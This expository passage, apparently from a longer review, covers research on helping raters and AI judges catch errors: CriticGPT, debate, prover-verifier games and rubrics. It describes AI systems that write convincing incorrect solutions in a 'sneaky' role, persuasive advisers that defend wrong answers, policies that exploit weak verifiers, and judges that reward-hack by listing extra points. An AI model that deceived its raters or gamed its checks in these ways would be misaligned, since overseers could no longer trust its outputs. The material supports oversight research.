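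Raters still made more invalid critiques, because they listed more flaws overall. The published averages imply that valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

An improvement of this size could change which answer gets the higher learned reward. Raters who miss the error in the polished wrong answer pick that answer 80% of the time. If raters find the error 27% of the time, the wrong answer wins 58% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. If they find it 45% of the time, the wrong answer wins 44% and gets the lower reward.

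Reward models are usually trained on people's comparisons of outputs, but Saunders and colleagues could not show that their model's critiques help people make these comparisons. They tested this first, measuring accuracy against the combined choices of five unaided raters. Critiques written by people significantly improved accuracy, while the gains from model-written ones were within noise. The standard was also poorly suited to testing critiques, because if unaided raters all tend to miss a flaw, a rater who learns of it from a critique and changes their choice will be counted as wrong.

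A rater may also accept a critique without acting on it. In one published example, a summary said that soldiers had taken a girl's mother, when they had taken her father. An assisted rater marked this as a critical error but still gave the summary 7 out of 7, perhaps by mistake.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI later built a stronger critic for code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had annotators insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, describe each bug, and then rate several critiques of the altered program. They trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train the critic, CriticGPT, with PPO.

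CriticGPT was therefore also trained on human approval, and could have learned to write critiques that only sound right. The inserted bugs reduce this risk because an annotator who knows where the bug is can check whether a critique identifies it. Annotators agreed with each other less about critiques of unaltered programs. Critics trained without the inserted bugs also did much worse in an automated evaluation.

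For comparison, annotators with a median of five years' Python experience wrote their own critiques. They could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than the annotators did. On programs with naturally occurring errors, annotators preferred the model-written critiques to the human ones 63% of the time.

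The models also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. In another condition, annotators edited CriticGPT's critiques, often by deleting comments. The edited critiques were about as thorough as the originals and contained fewer false or trivial complaints, though still more than critiques that people wrote alone.

These tests leave out the errors that matter most for training, which are the model's own mistakes that annotators miss. People had inserted some of the bugs, which may differ from natural ones, and an annotator had already noticed the natural errors. McAleese and colleagues came closer to testing missed errors by running CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that an annotator had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another annotator reviewed the answer with the critique and, in 24% of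 these cases, found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second annotators gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of supposedly flawless answers.

This is good evidence that the training data contained errors annotators had missed, but the two percentages are not directly comparable. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which probably contained more errors than the rest. The study also had no gold labels, so a convincing but false critique may have led some annotators to lower a rating. In the other 76% of cases, the annotator did not find a problem that serious.

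McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on ratings made with critiques, because of the cost. They assumed that ratings that catch more bugs would produce a better policy, but noted that this might be wrong because critics can remove some human biases and add new ones that are just as consistent. False complaints that fall at random on good and bad outputs act like raters' slips and mostly shrink the reward gaps. But if a critic always objects to an unusual but correct way of writing a program, the reward model will learn to penalise it.

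Longer critiques catch more real bugs but also report more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one whose reward plus a bonus for each comment was highest. They did not know which balance would be best for training, because finding out would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each setting.

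### Two debaters and a judge

A critique can be wrong with nobody to argue against it, so debate adds an opponent. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY. The judges could not read the story, but two language models that could read it argued over three rounds, one for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. The judge then chose between the two answers. Other judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the rest.

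| Help for the judge | Accuracy of people | Accuracy of an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and an AI judge that could read the whole story reached 92.5%, so debate closed about three fifths of the gap between guessing and reading the story. People judged no more accurately when they could also question the debaters.

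Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people as judges, gave them weeks of trial questions, and kept the 21 who agreed most with others and explained their choices best. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had earlier found that debate did not help people answer such questions, in experiments with human debaters and only one or two rounds.

The result most relevant to reward models comes from Khan and colleagues, who used best-of-N selection to make debaters and advisers more persuasive, keeping the arguments that another model predicted a judge would favour. This raised the AI judge's accuracy in debates, because debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. Accuracy fell when the judge heard from a single adviser, because advisers improved more at defending wrong answers.

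Ordinary training on approval resembles the case with the single adviser, because the policy learns to write what raters approve of and no opponent points out its mistakes. Comparing two outputs gives the rater slightly more information, but the same policy usually writes both, so they may share an error, and neither responds to the other.

Debate in this form depends on verified quotations. Software checked each quotation against the story and told the judge whether it matched word for word. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, an AI judge's accuracy fell. The judge was more accurate with the quotations alone than with both, so the debaters' own prose helped the wrong side more than the right one. Without verified evidence, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. The reward models in the experiment by Wen and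 colleagues had no protection against this.

Verification does not ensure that debaters quote the right passages. When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was most often because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

The judges in this experiment had the ability to judge the answers but lacked information, and a quotation can settle what happened in a story. A rater who can't follow a proof may be no better off after seeing the relevant line. Khan and colleagues add that their debaters were trained with RLHF, which inclines them to honesty, so the results might not hold for deceptive models.

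They trained neither a reward model nor a policy on the judges' verdicts. They cite Radhakrishnan (2023), who did train debaters with reinforcement learning, but in single-round debates without human judges. A developer who wanted to train on debate verdicts could keep only the confident ones. In debates without questions from the judge, people were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. But the reward model would then get no labels for the questions people found hardest.

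### Training a model to be easy to check

A developer can also help raters check outputs by changing the outputs rather than the raters' tools. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), people had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct, and they could do this reliably for the starting model's solutions.

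Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model with PPO, using an automatic check of the final answer as the only reward. Its accuracy rose, but people became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions, especially on problems it did not solve reliably. The solutions grew longer and solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, they were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

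The alternative, checkability training, alternates between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has two stages:

- *Verifier*: it learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, with the same Bradley-Terry loss as a reward model but with known answers in place of raters' choices.
- *Prover*: it solves problems in one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for solutions that are incorrect and convince the verifier.

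The next round's verifier also trains on the latest solutions, including those that fooled its predecessor. In the version that worked best, the prover's reward is

reward = s × (verifier's score − average score for the group)

for solutions that score above the group's average, and −1 for all others. Here s is +1 if the solution's correctness suits the role and −1 if it doesn't. An incorrect solution in the helpful role therefore loses more, the more convincing it is.

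Over the rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people judged them faster and more accurately. By the end, people found them as easy to judge as the starting model's, and far more of them were correct. The prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They suggest that a model might avoid it by first reasoning without having to be readable and then writing a separate, readable proof.

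The same training produces a model that is good at writing plausible errors. In later rounds, sneaky solutions contained subtler mistakes and people judged them less accurately, but this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed. Such solutions could serve as hard test cases for critics and raters.

The method's results depended on the verifier's size. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, the provers were weak and their solutions were hard to follow. When the two were the same size, the prover was accurate but its solutions were hard to judge. Poorly chosen training settings might explain these failures, but it is still unclear which verifier would suit a much more capable prover.

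Unlike the work on critiques and debate, this experiment trained a policy and then tested people on its outputs. But its reward came from known answers and a small verifier, so it does not show that better human ratings train a better policy. Because the method needs known answers, it also cannot be used, in its present form, for the work that raters find hardest to check.

### A policy trained on more careful checking

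Ma and colleagues came closer to that test with answers to search-engine queries. One annotator checked each sentence against supporting documents, and another then researched whether it was true. Ma and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels and used it with GRPO to train a 32-billion-parameter policy. They trained other policies on a preference reward, which came from a model that compared each answer with a reference answer, or on both rewards.

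GPT-4.1 graded the results on 94 difficult search queries and 100 questions from CRUD, a public dataset. The table shows the number of answers with no incorrect sentences and the average share of correct sentences.

| Reward | Search: fully correct | Search: correct sentences | CRUD: fully correct | CRUD: correct sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48 | 88.8% | 66 | 90.8% |
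| Preference | 53 | 86.7% | 76 | 91.8% |
| Correctness | 50 | 88.8% | 84 | 89.5% |
| Both | 59 | 91.6% | 86 | 94.9% |

The preference reward alone lowered the share of correct sentences on the difficult queries, although it produced a few more perfect answers. The correctness reward alone hardly helped on those queries. The policy trained on both did best on every measure, and GPT-4.1 also judged its answers more useful.

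Its lead over the preference reward was 6 fully correct answers on one test and 10 on the other, which could be due to chance with so few questions. The comparison also can't show how much the extra research contributed, because it doesn't include a policy trained on the first annotators' quicker labels. Measuring that would require training two policies on the same outputs, one with quick labels and the other with careful ones.

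### AI judges

An AI judge can read the whole passage every time, which avoids the errors human raters make when they run out of time, but other kinds of error remain. Khan and colleagues found that their AI judges favoured longer arguments even when these were worse, changed some verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and were overconfident. The judges also sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite instructions not to. Strict word limits dealt with the length bias and judging every debate in both orders with the position bias, but there is no equally simple remedy for a judge that accepts invented evidence.

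Adding a second AI judge to check the first one's reasoning may not help much unless the second judge has a human critique to compare it with. Wang and colleagues, who found that many of AI judges' correct verdicts came with flawed explanations, tested this on 49 critiques that people had labelled sound or unsound. When asked directly whether a critique was correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the label 73% of the time and GPT-5 mini 49%. When the models instead compared the critique's main points with those in a human critique, agreement rose to 92% and 86%.

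Wang and colleagues used this comparison to train judges. A wrong verdict earned 0 and a right one earned 1, plus a bonus if the judge's main points matched those in the human critique. Judges trained this way chose the better output more often than judges rewarded only for their verdicts. Because human critiques are expensive, the researchers trained another model to predict the bonus for comparisons without one, and kept updating that model as the judge changed.

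Even this reward tended to cause reward hacking when it measured only how many of the human points a judge covered, presumably because a judge can cover more of them by listing more points. The researchers therefore used a measure that also penalizes surplus points. These results concern the judge's accuracy, and Raychev and colleagues found that a more accurate judge does not always train a better policy. Human error can also still affect the judge, because an annotator who overlooks a false claim writes a critique that teaches the judge to overlook it.

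Kirchner and colleagues avoided that problem by training their verifiers with known answers, but policies could still exploit these verifiers. In one test, the verifier's score was the prover's only reward. When the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, this training could push the prover's accuracy below 20%, and the verifier needed several rounds of training on deceptive solutions to withstand the attack. After the first round, a verifier about ten times larger withstood every attack they tried, within the 8,000 training steps they allowed. Training can therefore make a judge much harder to fool, at least in school mathematics, where every mistake it makes is easy to identify and correct.

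### Rubrics and automatic tests

A rubric lists what the judge should look for, so a vague impression of quality counts for less. People can also read the criteria and object to them. But an error that no criterion covers doesn't lower an output's score.

Such an error can earn reward if it helps to meet another criterion. Suppose 0.3 of the total score depends on supporting claims with specific evidence. One output invents a statistic, and another states that no figures exist. If the judge can't tell that the statistic is false, the first output scores 0.3 higher, and optimisation at β = 5 multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 4.5. Human raters make the same mistake when they trust an impressive number, but here it comes from a gap in the rubric and an error in the judge's marking. In the *MatrixReward* experiments, a language model also wrote the rubrics, so its omissions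 affected the reward too.

Automatic tests avoid errors of impression, since running a program gives the same result however confident its comments sound. However, they miss failures on inputs they don't cover. A program that fails on 5% of inputs will pass two randomly chosen tests 90% of the time, and 34 tests only 17% of the time. Adding tests helps if the omissions are random, but if nobody thinks to test an empty list, a program that fails only on empty lists will pass however many tests there are.

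Yang and colleagues point out that even when a program does the checking, people usually supply the reference answer or the tests, so they still influence the target. Some newer methods use neither and instead reward a policy for certainty or for agreement among its own answers. If most of its answers to a question share the same mistake, such a reward makes the mistake more common. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence.

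In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the policy was trained without human ratings, on a reward based on two simple, incomplete tests. Yet after training, raters approved more of its wrong programs.
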